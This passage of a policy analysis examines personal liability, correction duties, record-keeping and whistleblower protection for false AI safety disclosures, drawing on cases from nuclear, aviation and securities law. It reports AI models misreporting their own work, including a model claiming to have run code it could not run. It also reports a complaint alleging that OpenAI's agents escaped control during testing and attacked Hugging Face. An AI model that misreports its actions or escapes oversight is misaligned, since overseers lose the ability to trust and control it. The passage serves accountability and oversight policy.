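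When knowledge is divided among staff, responsibility therefore falls mostly on the company, which can be strictly liable for an inaccurate report, and on any manager who has the duty described earlier to take reasonable steps. A rule based on knowledge should apply only if someone kept the facts apart on purpose. An executive who forbade the testing and release teams to share information, because of what they might discover, would meet the 2014 test for deliberate ignorance.

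### Statements that nobody corrected

People can also learn the truth after publication. Suppose the manager in our example opens the engineer's message ten days after the launch. The manager was honest when writing the paragraph, but now knows that the company's website contains a false claim about a safeguard against biological weapons.

A true claim can also become false after it is published. If the company had tested the filter on the released model, the report would have been accurate on launch day. A month later, an engineer might loosen the filter because it was blocking legitimate biology questions. The claim would still be on the website, and readers would assume it described the current filter.

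Under American securities law, courts often require a company to correct a statement that it later finds was false from the start, but they disagree about whether it must update one that was true when made. Nuclear law is clearer about urgent facts. Section 50.9, which requires accurate information, also gives a licensee two working days to notify the NRC after identifying information with significant implications for public safety.

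California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not say how quickly a developer must correct one. New York's daily fine for uncorrected errors applies only to errors in the developer's registration. A ban on "making" a false statement may not cover a manager who learned that the statement was false only after making it. An AI law should therefore separately require anyone responsible for a safety disclosure who learns that it is materially false to report this promptly, and require the developer to publish a correction. Deliberately staying silent would then be a violation in itself.

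### A safe harbour for prompt correction

A duty to correct requires the manager to report the error, but staying quiet may look safer, even though it is wrong. Reporting creates a written record that the manager was responsible for a false disclosure and had the warning in their inbox for ten days. A safe harbour, which guarantees that a person who meets certain conditions will not be penalised, would remove much of the temptation to stay quiet.

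For decades, pilots in the United States who unintentionally break a flight rule have been able to report it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. If they do, the Federal Aviation Administration can still find that they broke the rule, but it will generally not fine them or suspend their licences. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

For AI disclosures, a safe harbour might have these conditions:

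1. The person did not know that the statement was false when they made or approved it, and had not deliberately avoided finding out.
2. They reported the error to the regulator, or to a contact whom the developer had named for this purpose, within ten working days of learning of it. The limit would be 24 hours if the error concealed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
3. They reported it before learning that a regulator, auditor or journalist had discovered it.
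4. The report identified the false statement and gave the correct facts as far as the person knew them.

The safe harbour would protect the person from a fine or ban, but the company would still have to correct the disclosure. If the manager reported that the version number was wrong and the chief executive then blocked the correction until a fundraising round had closed, the manager would be protected, and the chief executive, who would now know about the error, would be liable for hiding it.

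If corrections carried no penalty, companies might publish first and check later. That is a good reason to still fine the company, perhaps at a reduced rate, and to treat repeated corrections as evidence that its checks do not work. It is also a reason to exclude people who lied from the start. Someone who knowingly published a false claim to win approval for a launch should not escape punishment by admitting it once the model is on sale.

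Federal perjury law similarly lets some witnesses who lie in court avoid prosecution by admitting the lie during the same proceeding. Most courts require the admission to come before the lie has substantially affected the case and before it is obvious that the lie has been or will be exposed. Section 1001 has no such defence. An AI law could let someone who admits a lie seek a lighter sanction on similar terms, since the regulator would still want to learn the truth early.

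Under the conditions above, a correction must also say that the earlier statement was false. According to the opinion the NRC staff filed, Geisen realised straight after the meeting on 11 October 2001 that the videos from 1998 and 2000 did not show every nozzle, and he decided to fix the error in later submissions. The table sent six days later showed fewer nozzles for those two years, but the company then relied on the 1996 inspection, and its figure for that year was wrong too. If Geisen had told the NRC that the slide was false, a reviewer would have had good reason to ask for all three videos.

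## What records would be needed to prove a deliberate misstatement

The NRC had videos, emails and approval sheets from Davis-Besse, but it could not prove that David Geisen knew the company's statements were false. An investigator at an AI developer might have much less evidence. To show that someone deliberately put the false claim about the biological-weapons test into the transparency report, the investigator must establish which version the laboratory tested, who knew this before publication, and who approved the sentence.

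### Records that answer each question

| Question | Useful records | What they might show |
|---|---|---|
| What was true? | Evaluation logs naming the model version and settings; the laboratory's letter; the release team's records | The laboratory tested version 3, and customers received version 4 |
| Who knew? | Messages, comments on drafts, attendance lists, logs of who opened which file | The writer opened the letter and replied to it |
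| When did they know? | Timestamps, the report's revision history | The writer replied two days before publication |
| Who approved the wording? | Drafts, minutes of the release decision, sign-offs | The writer changed "an earlier version" to "the released version", and the head of evaluation approved the change |

A version number in a log can be wrong, so the log should also record the model's hash. This is a short string of characters calculated from the file containing the model's weights, and any change to the file changes the string. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a check of this kind, comparing the version that went through safety evaluation with the one in production. The hash covers only the weights, so the log must also record the filters and instructions used with the model during the test. Different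 hashes do not prove a material difference, because converting the file to another format also changes the hash.

Drafts are often the best evidence of intent. If the first draft correctly named the earlier version and someone replaced the phrase after reading the letter, that person will struggle to claim ignorance. But an editor who had never seen the letter might have made the same change to shorten the sentence. Comments on the draft may show which explanation is correct.

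Minutes and recorded dissent show what warnings people received. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee, looking for models that the company deployed despite unresolved safety concerns. A recorded objection also protects the person who made it. But an evaluator might object to releasing a model because they think it is too dangerous, and still agree that the transparency report describes the tests accurately.

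Even good records may prove only part of the case. Pao and colleagues report that, in the investors' lawsuit over Cruise, the court found the gaps between the company's public account and its regulatory record sufficient to plead both falsity and a guilty state of mind. The claims could therefore proceed, but the investors still had to prove them.

### Sub-certification, from the engineer to the chief executive

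Many listed companies ask managers to sign internal letters for their own part of a disclosure before the chief executive and chief financial officer sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. A division's finance manager might confirm that the division's figures are complete and list any exceptions, which a committee of senior staff then reviews. The Act does not require these letters, but companies use them because the two officers must vouch for controls they cannot inspect personally.

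The letters can become evidence against the people who signed them. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that a security statement on the company's website described protections the company did not have. The SEC also cited sub-certification letters that Brown had signed and that more senior executives relied on. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claims about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025, so no jury considered the letters.

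A chain for one transparency report might look like this:

| Signer | What the person confirms | Record attached |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Which version and settings each test used, how many attempts it allowed, and which results the report leaves out | Raw logs and the tested model's hash |
| Head of the laboratory's test team | The report describes the laboratory's work correctly | The laboratory's letter |
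| Release engineer | Which version customers will receive, and what changed after the tests | Release record and the released model's hash |
| Writer | Every factual sentence has a source, and the list of unresolved comments is complete | Draft with sources |
| Head of evaluation | The signed statements agree with the report, apart from listed exceptions | Exceptions and dissent |
| Chief executive | They have read the report and the exceptions and questioned the people responsible | Signed certificate |

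In the running example, the two engineers would attach different hashes, and the head of evaluation would have to explain the difference before signing, so the chain helps even when no single employee knows both versions.

Each person should sign only for what they know. An engineer who ran one test cannot honestly confirm that a 200-page report is accurate. The signatures should also apply to the final text, because otherwise someone could change a sentence after the engineer had approved it. The chief executive could reasonably rely on signed letters from more junior staff, unless he or she had noticed that two of them contradicted each other.

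### Tests and reports by AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, can now run evaluations and draft the results. An agent might read the laboratory's letter and still write that the laboratory tested the released version. If no employee had read the letter, the company could publish this false statement without anyone knowing it was false, and the nuclear rule would apply to no one.

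The company should keep the agent's instructions, the list of files it opened, the commands it ran and each of its drafts. The instructions could be particularly revealing, because a manager who asks an agent to obscure the version number will usually leave a written record, while the same request to a colleague might only be spoken.

A click on "approve" shows very little about how a person reviewed a report. Better evidence would show which original records the reviewer opened, what they corrected and which tests they repeated. If a reviewer approved 200 pages in four minutes, they probably did not read them, unless they had read a copy elsewhere. A simple solution is for the reviewer to choose some of the report's factual claims, trace each to the original log and record the result.

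A signer should be able to rely on an AI system much as they would on a subordinate, if the company has tested the system on this kind of work and a person has checked a sample. The system's own summary is not enough. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. A second AI system could check the first, but Gomez and colleagues warn that automated audit tools also need oversight, which could lead to an endless series of checkers, so at some point a person has to look at the original record.

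The certificate should state which tests an AI agent ran, which passages it drafted and who checked them. If no person ran or checked a test, an executive who certifies that they questioned "the people responsible" for it has signed a false statement.

### What developers must keep

The table sets out the retention rules in three state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

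| Law or bill | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Information redacted from a published document | Five years |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | The same, with an unredacted copy sent to the Under Secretary | At least five years from publication |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The full report of the yearly compliance audit | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
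| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Full reports by the government-licensed assessor, and supporting materials | At least five years from the end of the assessment |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | No retention period for employees' internal warnings | None |

The Californian rule, as printed in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires a developer to keep information only if it has redacted it. A developer that blacks out a test score must keep the score, but one that publishes a short summary without mentioning the score does not have to keep it under this rule. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a similar rule in New York.

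New York's original version went further and required developers to record and retain information on their tests, as National Law Review reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that developers would have had to keep a report of each yearly outside audit for the life of the model plus five years. The 2026 amendments appear to have removed the duty to keep test records. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers keep their safety protocols with the dates of every revision, according to the California Legislature. Those dates would show which protocol was in force when an executive claimed to have followed it.

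The FRONTIER Act's rule for very large developers is the most useful, because "materials supporting the report" could include test logs. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could also demand to see them. But the report is the outside assessor's, not the developer's own transparency report, and the House text does not define supporting materials. A log the assessor never asked for might not be covered.

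The bill gives the yearly compliance auditor access to records, systems and staff, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who read the laboratory's letter under those conditions might have to rely on memory when a prosecutor asked about it two years later. The rules for assessors of very large developers are better because restrictions must be reasonable and narrow, and the assessor's report must describe any material limits on access.

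The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires large frontier developers to set up, by 1 January 2027, a way for safety staff to report catastrophic dangers anonymously. The company must share each report and each update on its investigation with its officers and directors, although Pao and colleagues describe this as a quarterly summary. The reports themselves are better evidence than a summary, which could leave out the most alarming sentence. A plaintiff could use them to argue that the company knew its public account of the risk was false.

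SB 53 has a similar process that covers more. Employees in California can use it to report any violation of the law's transparency rules, which would include a false transparency report, while Connecticut's process covers only activity that poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Connecticut also forbids a company to share a report with any officer or director accused in it, whereas California only removes the duty to share it with them. Withholding the report protects the employee, but the report then cannot be used to prove that the accused executive received the warning. Connecticut's maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

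None of these rules specifically requires a developer to keep drafts of a transparency report, comments on them, staff messages, release-decision minutes or sign-offs, so a company could routinely delete most of them. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding that a company had purged key data under its standard policy before anyone could investigate an incident. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. That might be long enough for a security incident, but a false safety claim could take years to discover.

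### What an auditor could verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions. The last column applies these levels to the false claim about the laboratory's test.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Would the auditor find the false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a few weeks | Tests of the model, limited documents and the company's own statements | Probably not |
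| 2: several months | Decision records, interviews, samples of logs and repeats of some internal tests | Probably, if the auditor chose to check this test |
| 3: several years | Access to all company activities, including internal messages about safety | Very likely, and the messages might show who knew |
| 4: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very likely, even if someone had altered the log |

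At the second level, auditors check that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed. They can detect sloppiness and the selective use of favourable results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so a clean report at this level is weak evidence that nobody lied.

The higher levels would help an investigator more but are much harder to reach. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They guessed that a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

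Internal auditors have an advantage because they already work within the company's security system. Gomez and colleagues would give them role-based access and have them examine the most sensitive material in a "clean room" that blocks copying and records what they do. An auditor who sees only policies can confirm that a rule exists but not that staff follow it. Outsiders may still distrust a company that audits itself, which is one reason Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of internal auditors and outside specialists.

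Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is a fair way to judge the company's claim, but it would not show which employee lied, and a prosecutor would still need the underlying records.

### Destroyed and hidden records

Destroying evidence can be a more serious crime than the lie it conceals. Congress created section 1519 of title 18 in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after Arthur Andersen shredded documents about Enron. The section makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence a federal investigation, or a federal agency's proper handling of any matter within its jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years, compared with five for most false statements under section 1001. The section applies even if the investigation has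 not started, as long as the person had one in mind. Prosecutors charged Cruise under this section over its false crash report.

An engineer who changed the version number in a log to mislead the Commerce Department could therefore face prosecution even if the department never asked for the log. Section 1519 might not apply if the log mattered only to California's Office of Emergency Services. California's own offence of destroying evidence is a misdemeanour and applies only when the person knows someone is about to produce the evidence in a trial or official inquiry.

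Section 1519 also does not require anyone to create a record, and it does not prohibit routine deletion without a corrupt purpose. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction under an older obstruction law because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The court accepted that companies may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid policy on deleting documents.

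Companies can use this freedom by letting staff send disappearing messages. Google let employees use internal chats that vanished after 24 hours. In an antitrust case brought by the game company Epic, a judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve relevant chats and allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. Such an inference can help defeat a company in a civil case, but it does not prove what a particular employee knew. AI developers have no equivalent to stockbrokers' stricter duty to keep business messages. US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for letting staff use unapproved apps.

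Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An investigator can still ask the engineer which version the laboratory tested, even if someone copied a lawyer into an email about the version number. Lawyers' comments on a draft are harder to obtain, although they may explain why the wording changed. Courts can order disclosure if someone used the legal advice to further a crime or fraud.

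Legal privilege belongs to the company, so the company decides whether to release a privileged memorandum. It can hand over a memorandum that incriminates the employee who wrote the disputed statement if it wants leniency. It may also refuse to release the same memorandum when the employee wants to show that a lawyer approved the statement.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle in court, because a judge can order a company to disclose them under strict limits on who sees them. They are more of a problem for auditors and for regulators without secure facilities. Hashes help here too, since an investigator can compare two of them without seeing the model's weights.

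### Whether staff would write less down

Staff who expect investigators to read their messages may send fewer of them. An evaluator might phone a colleague instead of commenting on a draft, and meeting minutes might record the decision but not the debate. Honest employees would then lose evidence that could clear them, and managers would get fewer written warnings about problems.

Pao and colleagues give companies the opposite advice, to document the factual basis for every claim about AI before making it. Someone relying on SB 53's good-faith exception would need such a record to show that the statement was reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also argues that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' liability. It cites nuclear security research, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of governance can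 also make insurance and financing easier to obtain.

These arguments are stronger for companies than for employees, because cheaper insurance does not help an engineer whose message becomes evidence. Neither source measured whether staff write more or less when they might be personally liable. Test logs would probably survive, because computers produce them automatically and engineers need them for their work, but records of candid disagreement are much more likely to disappear.

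A law could reduce this problem by requiring a short file for each safety disclosure, as New York's cybersecurity rule does for its yearly certificate. The file would contain:

1. the logs and hashes for every test that the disclosure mentions;
2. each complete draft, with its comments;
3. a record of the release decision, in which every reviewer either states an objection or writes that they have none;
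4. the signed letters from the engineer up to the chief executive;
5. the instructions and activity logs of any AI agent that ran a test or drafted a passage.

A missing file would be a breach by the company, and the regulator would not have to prove that anyone lied. A reviewer could still raise an objection only by telephone, but would then have to write "no objection" in the file, and many people would hesitate to sign that when a colleague could contradict them. The company could delete ordinary chat messages on its usual schedule, unless someone had reported an error in the disclosure. It should keep the file until five years after it withdraws the model, because a false claim about a safeguard may be discovered only when the safeguard fails.

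## Whether the sanctions would fall on executives or engineers

An investigator with the complete file for a transparency report could identify everyone who handled a false sentence, but the file might not mention the executive who set the launch date and let staff know that delays were unwelcome. Critics of personal liability therefore worry that investigators would follow the documents to an engineer or middle manager and stop there. Four well-known cases from other industries give this worry some support.

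### Mark Forkner and the 737 MAX

Forkner was chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, a specialist post well below the company's senior executives. He dealt with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing's engineers had extended MCAS, an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down, to work at low speeds. Prosecutors alleged that Forkner discovered this in November 2016 and hid it from the FAA, which then left MCAS out of its report on training. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

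The main evidence of knowledge was a message to a colleague in which Forkner wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" helped the defence because it suggested he had believed his earlier statements when he made them. Prosecutors had to show that he deliberately stayed silent afterwards. According to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, his lawyers argued that he did not know about critical software changes the engineers had made, and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. FlightGlobal reported that two of the six original counts were dismissed in February 2022. The next month a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four. One juror thought the affair was more a failure of communication by the company and the regulator, according to Flying.

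The commercial pressure came from higher up. Koenig (2022), in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, reports prosecutors' claim that the deception helped Boeing save tens of millions of dollars in penalties it would have owed airlines for extra training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Technical pilots like Forkner don't make such promises, yet he was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. Boeing settled with the Justice Department for $2.5 billion, in an agreement stating that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle a civil SEC case alleging that he misled investors after the crashes, without admitting or denying the allegations.

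### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, was an executive, and the evidence against him was much stronger. In November 2016 he gave sworn testimony to the FTC, which was investigating an earlier data breach at the company. Ten days later, hackers told Uber that they had stolen more data, which turned out to cover about 57 million passengers and drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay them $100,000 under agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. He did not tell the FTC, or the Uber lawyers handling its investigation, about the new breach. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan edited a summary to remove the fact that the hackers had taken data.

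In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Trial evidence indicated that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in 2016, had known about that year's data breach and the payment to the hackers, but prosecutors did not charge him. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting the concealment and cooperating.

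### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

Brown was the vice-president responsible for security at SolarWinds when the company's website described its password rules and access controls as strong. To show that he knew otherwise, the SEC relied heavily on his own internal warnings, including a 2018 presentation describing the company's critical assets as very vulnerable. The SEC had told the chief financial officer that it might sue him as well, but it sued only the company and Brown. The SEC dropped its remaining claims in November 2025, without a trial or a penalty, after Brown had been a defendant for two years.

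Brown's case should worry anyone who runs safety evaluations, because a security chief who never wrote down a weakness would have been harder to sue. The same is true of executives who never asked about weaknesses.

### The Volkswagen defendants

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company told regulators that the cars met the limits. In its American guilty plea, it admitted that a supervisor at a 2006 meeting about the software had in effect told staff not to get caught.

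| Defendant | Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer who helped to design the software | Pleaded guilty in the US; 40 months in prison |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the company's environmental office in Michigan | Pleaded guilty in the US; seven years in prison |
| Four defendants in Braunschweig, May 2025 | Former head of diesel development | Four and a half years in prison |
| | Former head of drive electronics | Two years and seven months in prison |
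| | Former department head | 22 months, suspended |
| | Former head of development for the Volkswagen brand | 15 months, suspended |
| Rupert Stadler | Former chief executive of Audi, a subsidiary | Confessed in Munich in 2023; 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million |
| Martin Winterkorn | Former chief executive of the group | Charged in both countries; no verdict |

The evidence of what people knew varied with their rank. Liang admitted working on the software and helping to hide it from American officials. Schmidt admitted deceiving Californian regulators in 2015, but told the judge that he had followed a script from management and felt "misused by my own company". The Braunschweig court convicted its four defendants of fraud after a trial of more than three years. Stadler admitted only that he had let sales continue when he should have suspected that the cars were rigged. American prosecutors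 allege that Winterkorn was told of the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and agreed to continue it. He denies wrongdoing, and illness interrupted his German trial soon after it opened in 2024.

The most senior of the four defendants in Braunschweig received the lightest sentence. Location also affected who was punished, because Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Liang lived in California, and the FBI arrested Schmidt in Florida while he was returning from a holiday.

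### What four cases can show

These cases are famous partly because people thought the wrong person was prosecuted, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens. They also exclude every investigation that ended without charges. A chief executive who escaped prosecution may have been well protected, or may not have known about the wrongdoing. The defendants also differed in seniority. Forkner and Liang were specialists, Brown and Schmidt managed departments, and Sullivan was near the top of his company.

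The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 agreements, made between 2001 and 2014, in which US federal prosecutors let a company avoid conviction. He found that prosecutors had charged any individual in only about a third of the cases, and that most of those charged were not senior executives.

Chief executives go to prison for lying to investors, as the head of Kubient did, and Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos was sentenced to more than 11 years. This is probably because chief executives make the claims that raise money, while specialists answer regulators' technical questions. Safety disclosures are more like those technical answers, and the prosecutions over the Davis-Besse reactor also reached only engineers and a manager. It is therefore reasonable to worry that sanctions at AI companies would fall on engineers rather than executives, although four selected cases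 can't show how large that risk is.

The first big government case about a frontier developer's safety assurances names no individuals. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. The state alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of experimental models, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that allow the state to add people later. If it does, the engineers who ran the tests will probably have left more written evidence than the executives who wanted the tests finished.

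### Three ways to direct liability upward

A law could require each developer to name the executive responsible for a disclosure before publishing it, as British financial firms do for their main functions. At Boeing, that executive might have been the head of the 737 programme. An investigator would then have asked why nobody had made sure the engineers told Forkner about MCAS, and his private messages would have mattered less.

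But a company chooses whom to name, and the obvious choice may be its head of safety. Sullivan and Brown held the equivalent jobs in security. A head of safety who cannot delay a launch would be a convenient person to blame, so the law should accept only someone with the power to stop publication. It should treat the chief executive as responsible if the company names nobody suitable.

Confining certification to officers, the company's most senior managers, also solves the problem of internal certifications being used against the people who sign them. The SEC used Brown's internal sub-certifications against him, although SolarWinds' chief executive and chief financial officer had signed the public certificates. A legislature could allow sanctions for signing an internal letter only if the signer knew it was false. A dishonest engineer would still be liable under a rule modelled on nuclear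 regulation, and that seems right.

The third approach protects an employee who objects in writing. German civil servants have a similar protection. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell their superior, and then the next superior up. If both confirm the order, the official generally has to carry it out but is no longer personally responsible for it. The protection does not cover an act that the official can see is a crime.

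If this protection applied to AI companies, an evaluator who told the named executive in writing that the laboratory had tested an earlier version would face no sanction if the company published the claim anyway, and the executive could no longer plead ignorance. The protection should not cover someone who invented the false result, or who objected and then signed a statement that it was true. In the hypothetical case about the biological-weapons filter, the engineer who warned the manager and later approved the paragraph would lose the protection. That is harsh on the only person who raised the problem, so a regulator could reasonably limit the sanction to a public notice.

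Evidence from OpenAI suggests how useful such a record could be. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats say that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August. The omission does not prove that anyone meant to mislead Congress, because whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the warnings. If the law required developers to send written objections to a named executive, an investigator would know which executive to ask.

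### Who ends up paying

A fine on an individual may cost that person nothing if the company indemnifies them, which means paying their legal fees, settlement or fine. Delaware law allows this in a case brought by outsiders if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. The company can advance legal fees before anyone has decided whether the person meets this test, and it must reimburse a director or officer who wins.

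Senior executives usually have a contract that guarantees these advances, while a junior engineer may have to ask for them. California's Labor Code narrows the difference by requiring employers to cover what employees lose by doing their jobs or obeying instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employees believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. A writer who honestly repeated a false version number would therefore have a good claim, unlike one who had read the laboratory's letter.

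Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal fees, damages and settlements, especially when the company cannot. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final judgment. Until then the insurer pays for the defence, and it may fund a settlement in which nobody admits lying. Ordinary employees often have cover only in securities cases. In 2021 Volkswagen settled its claims against former executives for about €288 million, of which insurers agreed to pay €270 million and former chief executive Martin Winterkorn €11.2 million. Some shareholders challenged the deal in court.

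| Sanction | Can someone else bear the cost? |
|---|---|
| Legal fees | Usually, at least until a court finds deliberate wrongdoing |
| Damages or a settlement | Often, through the company or an insurer |
| Fine for carelessness | Often through the company, unless the law forbids it; many insurance policies exclude fines |
| Fine for deliberate deception | Rarely through insurance, and California bars insurers from covering wilful acts |
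| Recovery of bonuses under stock-exchange rules | No |
| Debarment, prison or a criminal record | No, although a company can keep paying the person |

A duty to take reasonable steps is the rule most likely to apply to executives, but the penalties for breaching it are the easiest to have reimbursed. Reimbursement is harder to get for deliberate lying, but a rule against that may apply mostly to the people who handled the data. A legislature that wanted executives to bear their own fines would have to forbid reimbursement, whereas debarment would need no extra rule. American law already forbids reimbursement for individuals fined under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribery of foreign officials, and Britain's FCA forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff.

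Clawbacks recover pay that executives have already received. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if misconduct forces a listed company to correct its accounts, the SEC can recover a year's bonuses and share profits from the chief executive and chief financial officer, even if the misconduct was someone else's. A newer SEC rule makes stock exchanges require listed companies to recover excess incentive pay from the previous three years from all their executive officers, regardless of fault. The company may not reimburse the executives or pay for insurance against the loss.

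Both rules depend on a correction to financial accounts, so a false transparency report would not trigger either, and neither applies to a private developer. A version for AI could recover launch bonuses when a developer has to correct a material safety claim. It would target the people who gain from a fast release, regardless of who wrote the claim. But executives would then lose money by admitting an error, so they might resist correcting it. Exempting mistakes that the company reports promptly, and that executives did not know about before the launch, would reduce this temptation.

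### Protection for staff who report a false claim

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

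These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the running example, the evaluation engineer would qualify, but the release engineer who knows which version customers will receive might not. California's general whistleblower law would probably cover the release engineer, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior.

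Neither law clearly protects someone who takes a concern to a journalist or an independent research group. Protection from an employer also doesn't extend to regulators, so an evaluator who reports a false claim that they once approved could keep their job and still be fined, unless the law also had a safe harbour for prompt correction.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on whom staff can safely talk to became a public issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

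OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research.

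The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak says the company told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
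- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information about a model's design to a news site. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the METR investigation, so conduct that had been normal a month earlier could end a career. They ask for written rules on working with outside safety groups, and fear that their dismissal will become an excuse to give auditors less access.

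The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company has good reason to guard unreleased designs. Nobody has shown that the three were dismissed for trying to correct a false safety disclosure, but the dismissals may still deter their colleagues from raising such problems outside the company. An evaluator who might once have told a contact at METR that a system card contradicts the test records may now keep quiet.

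SB 53 would help that evaluator little, since METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. A legislature could add the developer's appointed auditors and evaluators to the list of protected recipients, with a secure channel for confidential details. Staff could then warn the people checking the report without guessing whether they would be fired for it. A company could still dismiss someone who sent model designs to anyone else.

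## Whether personal exposure makes disclosures more accurate

In 2002, Congress made executives sign their companies' accounts, on the theory that people check what they have to sign. Economists have measured how investors reacted to the first signatures and whether companies manipulated their profits less afterwards, but they have not isolated the effect of the signature itself.

### The sworn certificates of 2002

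On 27 June 2002, a few weeks before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with more than $1.2 billion in annual revenue to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August. The order was close to an experiment. If investors had doubted the accounts, a company's shares should have risen when its executives signed.

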